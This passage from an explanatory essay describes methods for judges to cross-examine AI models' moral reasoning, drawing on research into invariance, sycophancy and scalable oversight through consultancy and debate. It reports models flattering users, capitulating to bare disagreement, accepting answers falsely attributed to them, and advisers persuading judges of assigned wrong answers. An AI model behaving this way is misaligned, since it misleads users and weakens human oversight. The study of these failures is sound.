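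That makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 60 conversations per dilemma for each of four models: GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored the replies from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). In a sample, its scores exactly matched those of two human raters 86 percent of the time, and the raters matched each other 94 percent of the time.

Adding irrelevant remarks, such as one about the lovely weather, made no practical difference to any model. But swapping the order of the two considerations reversed the recommendation in 13 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the model, and most often for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Splitting the considerations over two messages instead of one reversed it in 10 to 24 percent.

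Some of these reversals may be run-to-run variation. Tennant and colleagues set the models' randomness to its minimum, but they note that this doesn't eliminate it, and they didn't repeat the conversations under other random seeds because of the cost. By the earlier calculation, a model that gave its usual verdict in 87 to 93 percent of runs would reverse itself in 13 to 23 percent of cases even if order had no effect. The real variation was probably smaller at this setting, but they didn't measure it.

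Chance can't easily explain the direction of the changes, though. When the considerations came in separate messages, all four models leaned towards whichever came last. When both came in one message, the average effect of order was not significant for any of them. This suggests that a judge can guard against the effect by putting all the considerations in one message.

To test the effect of a user's opinion, the researchers scripted the model's first reply as "Well, what do you think you should do?" and had the user answer for or against the action. The final recommendations of GPT-5.4 Pro and the two Gemini models then moved towards the user's view by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points on a scale that spans two points. The Gemini models moved most. Some individual cases moved by as much as 1.5 points, though random variation would probably also produce a few large shifts. Claude Opus 4.6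 did not move significantly in either direction.

Claude's steadiness is only partly a strength, because Claude was also the least responsive model to new facts that should have mattered. In the AI-agent dilemmas, a new reason in favour of the action moved its recommendation by only 0.15 points on average. In the everyday dilemmas, the most responsive model moved by up to 0.66. In one conversation, Claude told the user that each new message had added constraints "to justify inaction". The complaint was reasonable, since another model had written the new constraint specifically to change Claude's mind. But a model that ignored everything would pass every invariance test, so the judge needs test cases as well.

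Tennant and colleagues also claim that models adjust their reasons to suit the user, which they call *moral deliberative sycophancy*, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that models shift their verdicts. In the charity case, Gemini 3.1 Pro told a user who leaned towards buying the cheap goods to go ahead, and gave the user's own feeling that this was practical as one of its reasons. A model that searched the replies for language rationalising the user's view found more of it when the user had stated a view. It also found some when the user hadn't, so it was detecting something broader than flattery.

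### Retelling the story

In real life, people rarely present a dilemma as a neutral summary with one point on each side. They tell a story, usually their own. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested how the way a story is told affects models' moral judgments. They collected 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers decide who was at fault. One model rewrote each post in 11 ways, and four others judged the original and the rewrites.

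Surface edits removed one minor sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Point-of-view edits retold the post either in neutral first-person language or in the third person, about "the main person". A verdict counted as flipped if it differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs of the original post. The table sets these flips beside a measure of run-to-run variation, the share of posts on which the three runs of the original did not all agree:

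| Model | Three runs of the original disagreed | Flipped after a surface edit | Flipped after a point-of-view edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond the models' own variation. That is roughly right for DeepSeek V3, but GPT-4.1 flipped almost twice as often as its three runs disagreed. The comparison also understates the effect of the edits, because three runs have more chances to disagree than two. If a model gives one of two verdicts with probability p, three runs disagree with probability 3p(1 − p) and two runs with probability 2p(1 − p), which is a third lower. Two runs of GPT-4.1 would therefore disagree by chance on about 2.6 percent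 of posts, though this is approximate because there were five possible verdicts. Surface edits seem to have had a small real effect on GPT-4.1, but more than nine in ten of its verdicts did not change. This fits Libert and colleagues' earlier finding that wording alone can change a verdict.

Point-of-view edits flipped 24.3 percent of verdicts, far more than chance could plausibly explain, but point of view may not be the main cause. The original Reddit posts were already in the first person. The first-person rewrite kept that point of view but removed the forum's slang, and the researchers also replaced the forum's verdict labels with neutral ones. Verdicts flipped 21.3 percent of the time with this rewrite, compared with 27.3 percent for the third-person rewrite, so most of the effect appears even when the narrator's point of view stays the same. To test point of view alone, a judge can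 change "I" to "a doctor" and leave the rest of the text and the form of the answer unchanged.

Verdicts also depend a good deal on the format of the prompt and the answer. On 100 unedited posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 percent of verdicts. Moving the instructions into the system message, a separate field where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5 percent overall and 39 percent for GPT-4.1. When the researchers gave the models only the post and let them respond freely, the verdicts differed 55 percent of the time. That last figure is unreliable, because software sorted the free replies into five categories and, when checked, agreed with each of two human raters only about half the time. The other figures are reason enough to keep the format fixed, and perhaps to test format as a seventh kind of change.

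Even four reasoning models, which work through a question before answering, reversed their answers 19.4 percent of the time when the question's format changed.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found that a declared opinion can backfire. In one post, a man describes trying to talk his girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious, and asks whether he was wrong to question her choice. The edited version replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong. Three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him. Across all posts, adding this kind of self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. The judge therefore can't assume that a stated opinion always pulls the answer towards itself, and should test opinions in both directions. (A person's attitude to their own past conduct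 may also be a fair thing to judge them on, which is less true of a doctor's opinion about two patients.)

A judge can spot fragile verdicts in advance, with little effort, by asking the model the same question several times. When a model's answers to a post varied a lot over repeated runs, its verdict was roughly twice as likely to flip after an edit as when it nearly always gave the same answer. Verdicts that blamed everybody or nobody were also much less stable than verdicts that blamed the other person. The ventilator case has no villain, so a judge should expect the verdict on it to be fragile.

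### When the two questions aren't the same

The easiest mistake in an invariance test is to change the question without noticing. Himmelreich's experiment contains a good example based on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever would divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. When asked "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o answered yes in 14 percent of 100 runs. When asked "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?", it answered yes in 99 percent.

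Only 17 percent of the answers to the first question were a clear no, and another 69 percent were refusals or gave no clear answer, so this is less of a reversal than it looks. If the judge left out the non-answers, the comparison would be 45 percent yes against 99 percent, which is still a large gap but a different finding. The judge should therefore count non-answers separately instead of dropping them or treating them as a no.

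Himmelreich thinks asking for advice ("Should I...?") triggered the refusals. That can't be the whole explanation, because a version that kept "Should I" but described the dilemma in full, instead of just naming it, got a yes every time.

The two questions also differ in meaning. An act can be permissible without being what one should do, so someone could consistently answer no to the first and yes to the second. In the ventilator case, if a model treats either choice as permissible, it could answer yes to "Would it be permissible to give it to the 35-year-old?" and to the same question about the 65-year-old without contradicting itself.

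Reversing the options is a cleaner change. When Himmelreich replaced "Yes or No" with "No or Yes", GPT-4o's share of yes answers stayed at 14 percent, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini's fell from 100 to 88 percent. The reversal had a larger effect on OpenAI's o3 in the footbridge dilemma, in which saving five people means pushing one person to their death. Its refusals fell from 55 to 28 percent and its no answers rose from 40 to 66 percent, so the order mostly affected whether it answered.

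GPT-4o-mini failed a more basic check. It kept answering yes to the trolley problem even when the prompt swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". Its 100 percent result is therefore weak evidence of whether it favours pulling the lever. All these models are old now, but the check takes a minute and is worth repeating on a new one. In the ventilator case, the judge can ask in half the runs whether the younger patient should get the ventilator, and in the other half whether the older patient should. If the model says yes to both, it either has a habit of agreeing or holds a muddled position.

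Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, report contradiction rates of up to 78 percent in models' moral reasoning, but a more serious case of mismatched questions is behind that figure. They wrote four scenarios, each with three prompts for each of three schools of ethics: deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, which looks to a person's character. They turned the replies into logical formulas and checked pairs of them for conflicts. The three models were small, the largest with 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the results may not apply to the models most people use.

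The 78 percent comes from one scenario under one school, where seven of nine pairs of replies conflicted. Across the whole experiment, the published tables add up to 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18 percent.

Even those seven conflicts are doubtful, because the wording of both prompts favors a no. In the scenario, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. The first question is whether this lie is morally correct, and its wording describes the lie as a violation of the duty to tell the truth. The second is whether *telling the truth* would be correct, and its wording describes that as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect her. A model that approved of the lie should answer yes to the first and no to the second.

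In the worked example, one reply concludes that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and the other that it depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as an inconsistency because the two formulas "do not completely align", though most readers would say the replies agree.

Another pair of prompts concerns how to divide a library budget. In one, funding small rural branches would do more good than expanding busy ones. In the other, an even split would reduce total library use. A model that bases its answers on outcomes should respond to that difference.

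Before comparing answers, the judge should write down which pairs of answers a consistent person could give. For "Should the 35-year-old get it?" and "Should the 65-year-old get it?", a consistent person could say yes to one and no to the other, or no to both if they prefer a lottery. If a consistent person could give any pair of answers, the questions can't test consistency.

### Who decides that a feature is irrelevant

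Tennant and colleagues compare a model that reverses its verdict when the considerations are reordered to one that claims 3 + 1 = 4 but 1 + 3 = 5. The comparison is fair for order, which hardly anyone thinks matters morally. But we can prove that order doesn't matter in addition, whereas for most features of a moral case someone has to judge whether they matter, and that judgment can be wrong.

One of the surface edits in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment removed the sentence giving the narrator's age, height and weight from a post about body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. The edit was supposed to remove only background detail, but these facts could well matter in a quarrel about someone's body. The researchers acknowledge that a retelling can change how deliberate an act seems or how close two people seem, and that such changes may be morally relevant.

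A user's opinion is another doubtful case. If a doctor who has never met the patients leans towards the younger one, that shouldn't affect the model's verdict. But if the 65-year-old patient writes, "I think the younger one should have it", the patient may be giving up their own claim, and a good adviser would take that into account.

Whether a change is relevant can also depend on the principle the judge is testing. If the judge changes one patient from a man to a woman, this makes no difference under row 6 of the record, provided the question states how many years each patient could expect to live. If the question states only their ages, the patient's sex does matter, because women live longer on average. A judge who believes sex should never count then has an objection to the principle, but the model has applied it correctly.

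The judge can avoid some of these disputes by asking the model beforehand, "Which details of this case could change without changing your verdict?" and adding the answer to the commitment record. If the model lists the patients' sex as irrelevant, but its verdicts in fresh sessions change when the patients' sex is changed, its behaviour contradicts its own statement, regardless of which details the judge considers relevant.

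A second check is to ask people who disagree about the verdict whether the change should matter. Someone who would draw lots and someone who would choose the younger patient can agree that the order in which the question mentions the patients makes no difference. They may disagree about whether it matters that the 35-year-old has two small children. If so, the judge should treat the children as a test case. If mentioning them changes the verdict, the model is giving weight to dependants, and the judge can ask it to defend doing so.

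## Asking for the strongest objection and pressing it

In every test so far, the judge has had to find the weak point in the argument. The model may know of a better objection than any the judge can think of, since, as Zhu and Lazar found, strong models list most of the considerations that philosophers do. The judge can ask for it directly:

1. What is the strongest objection to your argument?
2. Which row of the record does it attack?
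3. Who holds this view, and where do they defend it?
4. What would you have to show in order to answer it?

The judge also asks how confident the model is in its verdict, once before the first question and again after the last.

Suppose the model replies that life expectancies are only estimates, and its confidence falls from 85 to 83 percent. (The model's replies are again invented.) This objection applies to row 3, any statistician would agree with it, and better data would answer it. It is true but almost useless, because the younger patient's lead is so large that the model can accept the objection without changing its conclusion.

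A quick test of strength is to ask what would follow if the objection were completely right. If the verdict and the principle would both survive, the judge asks for an objection that would bring one of them down. Here are three:

| Objection | What it attacks | Who holds it | What an answer would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule puts some people last because a disability will shorten their lives. | Row 6 | Many disability-rights advocates | Why a short prognosis may count against someone when its cause may not |
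| Both patients would lose everything, so they have equal claims. | Row 8, and with it the verdict | John Harris, for any two patients under 70 | Why the size of a loss matters when each patient's loss is total |
| The rule can let two people die to save one who has more years left. | Rows 6 and 8 | Anyone who would save the most lives first | Why years should outrank lives |

Only the objection from equal claims challenges the verdict on the original two patients, because the case mentions no disability and either choice saves one person. The other two objections challenge the general rule, which matters more than the verdict to a hospital that wants to use the rule again. The judge should ask separately for the strongest objection to the verdict and the strongest to the rule.

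Nobody can check the model's confidence figure against results, so it means little by itself. But if the model calls the objection from equal claims "serious" and keeps its confidence at 85 percent, the judge can ask why a serious objection didn't lower it.

### Checking that the objection is a strong one

A model may, without any intent to mislead, pick an objection that is easy to answer. Writers of persuasive essays often do this, and models have learned from many such essays. There is little direct evidence on how often models do it, but there is evidence on how well they tell better arguments from worse ones, a skill needed to pick the strongest objection.

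De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, gave two of Google's Gemma-4 models 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated for quality. Where people strongly preferred one argument, the larger model agreed with them 95 percent of the time. Where people rated the two nearly equal, it agreed 57 percent of the time, little better than chance. (Both figures exclude pairs on which the model called a tie or changed its preference when the order of the arguments was swapped.) So a model can probably tell a weak objection from a good one, but the judge shouldn't rely on its choice among several good ones. It's better for the judge to ask for three or four objections and rank them without the model.

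The judge can then check the list in three ways. The first is to compare it with published work. A search for criticism of counting life-years should turn up Harris's view and the Belgian and Spanish positions on age. If the model's list contains nothing like them, it omits the main opposition. The judge should also confirm that the people the model names hold the views it attributes to them, because models sometimes invent references.

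The second is to open a fresh session, give only the facts of the case, and ask for the best argument for drawing lots. If that argument contains a point missing from the original list, the judge adds it. Carro and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model's own leaning need not spoil the argument it gives.

Asking a model for the other side changes what it writes. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on statements that rest on a doubtful assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". Their scores imply that it normally went along with the assumption about 84 percent of the time, but only about 21 percent when the prompt also asked for two opposite perspectives. The model challenged the user more often, but the scores don't show whether its challenges were good.

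The third check is to ask whether an opponent would accept the wording. The economist Bryan Caplan calls this an ideological Turing test, which people pass if they can state a view they reject so well that its supporters take them for one of their own. "Some people feel this is unfair to the elderly" would fail because it presents a reason as a feeling. "Each patient has one life to lose, and having more years in it doesn't give anyone a stronger claim to keep it" would probably pass. If the judge knows someone who would draw lots, the simplest test is to show them the sentence.

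A good objection may also help the judge, who may have started to like a fluent argument. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Without further instructions, people rated the study that agreed with them more highly. Telling people to be fair and unbiased did little to help. Asking people whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had found the opposite result largely removed the bias.

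The judge can likewise ask, "Would I have accepted reasoning of this quality if it had ended in a lottery?" The experiment was about weighing evidence, so its result may not carry over fully to moral arguments. Its participants also had to do the imagining themselves, and a judge who only reads the model's objection may benefit less. That is a reason for judges to write down their own best objection before asking for the model's.

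### Four kinds of message

Once the judge has a strong objection, the next step is to press it. To tell the effect of the objection from the effect of the pressure, the judge opens several branches from one point in the conversation, sends a different kind of message in each, and asks for the verdict again:

| Message | Example | What a sound respondent does |
|---|---|---|
| A new reason | "Poorer people tend to die younger, so your rule will tend to pass over the poor." | Answers it or revises row 6, having said that income should never count against a patient |
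| A repeated reason | "But both patients stand to lose everything." | Stands by its answer, since row 9 already records this |
| Bare disagreement | "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Stands by its answer |
| An irrelevant remark | "The ward was repainted last month." | Stands by its answer |

A sound respondent should generally change its verdict only for the new reason, and only as much as that reason warrants. Bare disagreement from someone who knows more can also justify a small change, because it is weak evidence, and so can a repeated reason if the model misread it the first time. As with invariance tests, the judge needs to run each message several times. The irrelevant remark also serves as a baseline, since it shows how often the verdict changes without a challenge.

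In ordinary conversation a good reason often comes with pressure. Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, separate the two by crossing them. Each message contains either a relevant fact or a filler that adds nothing, and either a push from someone with a stake in the answer or a neutral remark from the same person. That makes four combinations. Suppose the ventilator model abandons its verdict in 10 percent of runs with neither a new reason nor pressure, in 50 percent with the reason alone, in 30 percent with pressure alone, and in 80 percent with both. The effect of each is its average over the two settings of the other:

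- Reason: ½ × [(50 − 10) + (80 − 30)] = 45 points
- Pressure: ½ × [(30 − 10) + (80 − 50)] = 25 points

A judge who had tried only the last combination would have concluded that the model was open to argument, and missed how much of its change of position came from pressure. The pressure effect can also be negative, meaning the model moves away from whatever the user wants. Guo and Cui sometimes saw this after adding instructions to resist pressure. They tested small models, and the differences between models often changed with the exact set-up, so their design is more useful to a judge than their results.

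*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) suggests an easier version. The paper compares how often a model accepts a counterargument when a user raises it as a follow-up with how often it does when both arguments appear side by side. The judge can paste the ventilator argument and the objection into a fresh session, without saying who wrote either, and ask which is stronger. If the model prefers the original there but dropped it in conversation, it probably didn't do so because of the objection's strength.

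### How models respond to pushback

On factual questions, researchers can tell whether a model was right to change its answer. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) had the user suggest a wrong answer after a model had answered correctly, and ask whether the model was sure. Three of the four small open models they tested abandoned the correct answer in 50 to 74 percent of cases on average. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, did so in 17 percent.

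Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on moral judgments in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*. They asked thirteen models whether the behaviour in a picture was morally wrong, then disagreed with the answer without giving a reason. GPT-4o changed its answer on 2.5 percent of the images in one collection and 8.7 percent in another. At the other extreme, Qwen2-VL-2B changed its answer on 48 and 73 percent.

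Qwen2-VL-2B had at first approved of the behaviour in 73 percent of those images, and after the user disagreed it condemned all of them. But it also went on condemning when the user disputed a condemnation, which suggests that it had settled on a single answer instead of following the user. A judge who pushes in only one direction could easily mistake this for extreme deference.

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen-3.7-Max, on 78 moral dilemmas. The models answered on a seven-point scale between two options, and the researchers then tried to influence them in three ways.

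When an argument supported a position one or two points from the models' own, they moved 30 to 50 percent of the way towards it on average. When the position was four or more points away, they moved only 7 to 24 percent of the way. Adjusting for the persuasiveness of the arguments changed these results little. Some of this could be reasonable, since a single argument may justify a small revision but not a large one. But a judge shouldn't take a model's refusal to reverse the ventilator verdict as proof that the objection failed. The judge can ask whether the model would accept a lottery weighted towards the younger patient and, if so, why the same reason doesn't support one with equal odds.

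Next, Wang and Koch falsely told models that they had previously given a different answer. GPT-4o then preferred the invented answer to its real one in 90 percent of trials, Qwen-3.7-Max in 42 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 19 percent and GPT-5.4 in 12 percent. This gives a judge reason to quote the commitment record word for word, because a careless paraphrase could lead a model to accept a commitment it never made.

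Seven of the eight models each kept between 26 and 47 percent of these adopted answers after being given an argument for their real view. Wang and Koch interpret this as loyalty to the adopted position. But the prompt containing the counterargument also repeated the false claim about the earlier answer, so the models may just have been influenced by that claim again.

Finally, Wang and Koch had three other copies of the model argue with it. GPT-5.4 held its position when one copy agreed and two disagreed. When all three disagreed, the probability it gave to its original answer fell by 38 percentage points on average. Wang and Koch treat this as social pressure, and the number of copies that disagree is not evidence. But each copy also gave an argument, and when all three disagreed, none of those arguments supported the model's answer.

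*TrolleyBench* tests how consistent yes-or-no answers to moral dilemmas remain after clarifying and contradictory follow-up questions. It compared DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Small, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1-mini with people, and rated the models' consistency as "middling". A judge needs to treat the two kinds of follow-up separately, because a clarification may supply a fact that justifies a different answer, while a contradictory question gives the model no reason to change its answer.

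A model can also end an argument more confident than it began. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) had models with different assigned personalities argue over 131 disputes for up to five rounds. The models typically grew more confident as they argued, even though the researchers had chosen disputes on which human opinion was evenly divided. If the ventilator model goes from 85 to 90 percent confident after hearing the objection from equal claims, the judge should still ask which sentence answered the objection.

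### Siding with whoever is speaking

Some models side with whoever is telling the story, even before anyone presses them. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 quarrels from the "Am I the Asshole?" forum in which readers had judged the narrator not at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other person's side. They then asked 11 models to judge both versions, using only the labels "at fault" and "not at fault". On average, the models judged both narrators not at fault in 48 percent of pairs.

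The rate was 15 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22 percent for GPT-5, 40 percent for GPT-4o and 68 percent for Meta's Llama-3 8B. The tests ran from March to September 2025, and newer models have since replaced most of the models tested. The verdicts are also an incomplete measure, because GPT-5 accepted both narrators' framing of the quarrel in 81 percent of pairs when it could reply freely.

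*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) argues that favouring both sides requires inconsistent judgments. That holds if one of the two must be at fault. But a model that finds little fault with either person has to clear both, because the test has no third label. Leniency has the same effect. A model that cleared 70 percent of narrators at random would clear both in 49 percent of pairs.

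In a five-week course project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) found that 52 percent of the retellings had lost important details. Using only the faithful ones lowered the measured sycophancy rate by 13 percentage points. Wang's experiments with different prompts still found real sycophancy, especially where the model was already uncertain. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 also did better than its V3 model. R1 cleared both sides in 49 percent of pairs, compared with 66 percent for V3.

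A model can learn to argue better and still clear both narrators. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma-4 model by rewarding it for good moral arguments, with the model itself judging their quality. After training, reversing the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas changed its verdict in 6.6 percent of cases, down from 14.3 percent. But the rate at which it cleared both narrators barely fell, from 45.3 to 44.0 percent.

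The ventilator case allows a cleaner test than the forum quarrels. The judge opens two fresh sessions, writing as the 65-year-old's daughter in one and as the 35-year-old's brother in the other, and asks in each whether the relative should get the ventilator. There is only one ventilator, so two yes answers would contradict each other.

### Revision, capitulation or evasion

After pressing the objection, the judge has to decide whether and how the model's position has changed. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a form the judge can borrow, in which the model states after a persuasive challenge whether its judgment is the same, modified or reversed, whether its main ethical framework has changed, and why. The judge should compare these answers with the commitment record, because a model may report "same" after dropping half its principle without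 saying so.

Here are three replies the ventilator model might give:

- "I said income should never count against a patient, and remaining years partly reflect income. I withdraw row 6, so the verdict needs another argument." This is a warranted revision. It names a reason that wasn't on the record, and follows the change through to the verdict.
- "You're right, I apologise. The ventilator should go to the older patient." If the judge had only asked "Are you sure?", this is capitulation.
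- "You raise an important point, and these decisions are never easy." This is evasion. The model hasn't defended row 6 or withdrawn it, so the judge asks which of the two it means to do.

A model that changes its answer on the third push and then gives a reason is harder to classify. *BayesBench* (2026), which shows models a quarrel bit by bit, counts support for the user as unwarranted if nothing revealed so far justifies it. The judge can apply the same standard by checking the record for anything new between the old answer and the new one. If the only new thing is the model's own late reason, the judge can put that reason to a fresh session in neutral words. If it doesn't change the answer there, the pushing probably caused the original change. Rabby and colleagues use a similar idea as a remedy, having the model judge the image again without the conversation.

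A model can also be too firm. One that never yields would pass three of the four message tests but fail the most important one. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to never yielding in Tennant and colleagues' tests.

Training a model not to give in can produce the same fault. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep correct answers under pressure, it gave in 33 percentage points less often on a set of fact-checking questions, but it also became 54 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when shown a note containing the evidence. A model can do both, since Qwen3-8B resisted pressure best and still corrected itself in over half of cases.

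All four models were 7 to 15 points less likely to correct themselves when the same note began with "I think". This is another reason for the judge to keep personal opinions out of the questions.

### What cross-examination does to witnesses

In experiments, cross-examination has made witnesses less accurate, though the American jurist John Henry Wigmore called it the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth. Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne (2003) interviewed five- and six-year-olds about an event they had taken part in, and months later challenged their answers as a defence lawyer might. Most of the children changed at least one answer, and they changed right answers as well as wrong ones, so children who had been accurate became less so. Tim Valentine and Katie Maras (2011) found that cross-examination also made adults less accurate about a filmed crime.

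The comparison with models holds in one important respect. If pressure can change right answers as well as wrong ones, a changed answer doesn't show that the first was wrong. The comparison is weaker in other respects. A witness relies on a memory that fades, while the model's argument remains in the conversation. The researchers knew what had happened, so they could count the witnesses' mistakes, but nobody can check the ventilator verdict that way. The questioners also set out to cast doubt on the witnesses' accounts, whereas a judge can ask open questions.

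Unlike a court, the judge can also ask again in a branch that starts before the pressure began. If the answers from before and after the pressure differ, both belong in the commitment record, along with any reason that came up between them. If none did, the judge has no more reason to trust the later answer than the earlier one.

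## How well human judges question AI systems

The witness studies measured how questioning affects the person answering. Other experiments measure how well the questioner does, and since 2022 the one answering has often been an AI system. Nearly all of these experiments use questions with known answers so that researchers can count the judge's mistakes. Studies of controversial subjects need known answers too, so *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* looked for claims that experts had already checked but that people still strongly disagree about. Few collections had such claims, and the study used 121 about COVID-19.

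The standard design is called *sandwiching*. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe it as choosing tasks that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people work with the model, and experts or an answer key are used only at the end to mark the results. Researchers hope to find methods of questioning that also work when no expert or answer key is available.

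Ethics is a case of that kind, but it has no agreed experts to fill the expert role in a sandwiching experiment. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* lists ethical questions and judges with strong prior opinions among the things it did not test.

The percentages in these experiments therefore don't carry over to moral arguments. A judge who is right 78 percent of the time about short stories may do better or worse on ventilators, and nobody could find out which. The judges' habits are more likely to carry over, because stopping too early or failing to ask for missing evidence depends little on the subject. The results also apply fairly directly to the factual rows of the commitment record, such as the life expectancies in row 3.

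### One adviser who may be wrong

In the experimental version of *consultancy*, a judge questions a single adviser who has been assigned an answer to defend. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, and the judge isn't told when. A judge who always agreed with the adviser would therefore be right 50 percent of the time.

This is harsher than ordinary use, where a chatbot normally argues for the answer it would have given anyway. Researchers call that arrangement *open consultancy*, and the judge in the ventilator case is in that position.

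The first of these experiments was closer to open consultancy. Bowman and colleagues let people chat with an AI assistant while answering hard multiple-choice questions. Newer assistants have since far surpassed the one they used. Some questions came from specialist exams, and others were about 5,000-word stories and had to be answered within five minutes. On the exam questions, people scored 57 percent alone and 75 percent with the assistant, while the assistant alone scored at most 66 percent. On the story questions, the figures were 49, 77 and 67 percent.

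These results come from only eight people. The researchers excluded two others who had outperformed the assistant without help, since sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which a judge of moral arguments never does, so they could learn which ways of questioning worked.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* then compared consultancy with debate. The experts, most of them from New York University's debate team, had read a science-fiction story that the judge had not. They could show the judge short verified quotations from it. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of stories but had models do the arguing. The judges in this table were all people:

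| Experiment | Who argued | Right with one adviser | Right with a debate | Right with no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | 74% | 84% | About 50% (guessing) |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% | About 50% (guessing) |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 88% | 60% |

The second row looks like an exception, probably because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. When it was the sole adviser, judges were right 87 percent of the time if it defended a wrong answer and 74 percent if it defended the right one. Dishonest human advisers, by contrast, fooled judges 40 percent of the time. It would be unwise to assume that today's models are as bad at defending wrong answers as GPT-4 was in 2023.

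Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used models as judges as well as debaters in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which let them cover nine tasks, including mathematics, programming and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was often no better than letting the judge answer alone. The ventilator judge is roughly in that situation, since the hospital's figures are available to everyone.

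Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to argue for. The judges were equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. The judges were weaker models than the adviser, so people might do better, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's persuasiveness as a sign that it is right.

Another obstacle to applying the story experiments to ethics is that a judge has much less to look up in a moral argument. Khan and colleagues point out that their results depend on verified quotations. Without such quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which it was right.

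### What the judge's own questions added

People did better with an assistant than without one, but that doesn't show that their questions helped. They might have gained as much by reading a single answer.

Khan and colleagues tested whether asking questions helps people judge debates. In the static version, a person read a finished transcript and chose an answer. In the interactive version, the person could also comment after each round, to ask for clarification or question one debater. Accuracy was identical in the two versions. The researchers found this surprising, since questions should let judges steer a debate towards whatever they are unsure about. Kenton and colleagues left interactive debates out of their experiments because of this result.

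In a debate, the opponent has every reason to ask the awkward question. In consultancy, where there is only one adviser, the judge has to ask it, and judges often failed to. In 52 percent of the mistaken verdicts in consultancy with human advisers, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Khan and colleagues found that this was also the most common error with AI advisers.

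*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing what questioning an AI adds in an ordinary chat. In the study, 192 people each answered four questions alone, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and then questioned an early OpenAI chat model. They were also given the techniques that had seemed to work for Bowman and colleagues' participants, such as asking for specific facts before an answer, and putting each option as a separate true-or-false question in a new conversation.

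Participants' accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent. But the model alone was right 75 percent of the time, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

The questions the model got wrong are more informative. Each of the 192 participants had one such question, and 72 answered it correctly. Tossing a coin would have produced about 96 correct answers, so the conversations were pulling people towards the model's mistakes. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had given the right answer this time. In 40, the participant had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. By that count, questioning helped participants reach the right answer in about a fifth of the 192 cases.

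That rate is low, but it isn't zero, and the participants were unfamiliar with these subjects and spent about seven minutes on each question. But Recchia and colleagues caution that looking for contradictions won't work against a model that is consistently wrong.

They also reanalysed the conversations from Bowman and colleagues' experiment. On the exam questions, people who reached the right answer had sent fewer messages on average than people who reached the wrong one (4.5 versus 5.6). A second set of data showed a larger difference (3.6 versus 5.8). The story questions showed no such relationship.

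This doesn't show that asking more questions does harm, because someone who knows the answer has little to ask, and a hard question leads to both a longer conversation and more mistakes. But it suggests that some of the original gains came from people answering what they knew and deferring to the assistant on the rest. That strategy doesn't help a judge decide whether the assistant deserves deference.

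### Judges who already have an opinion

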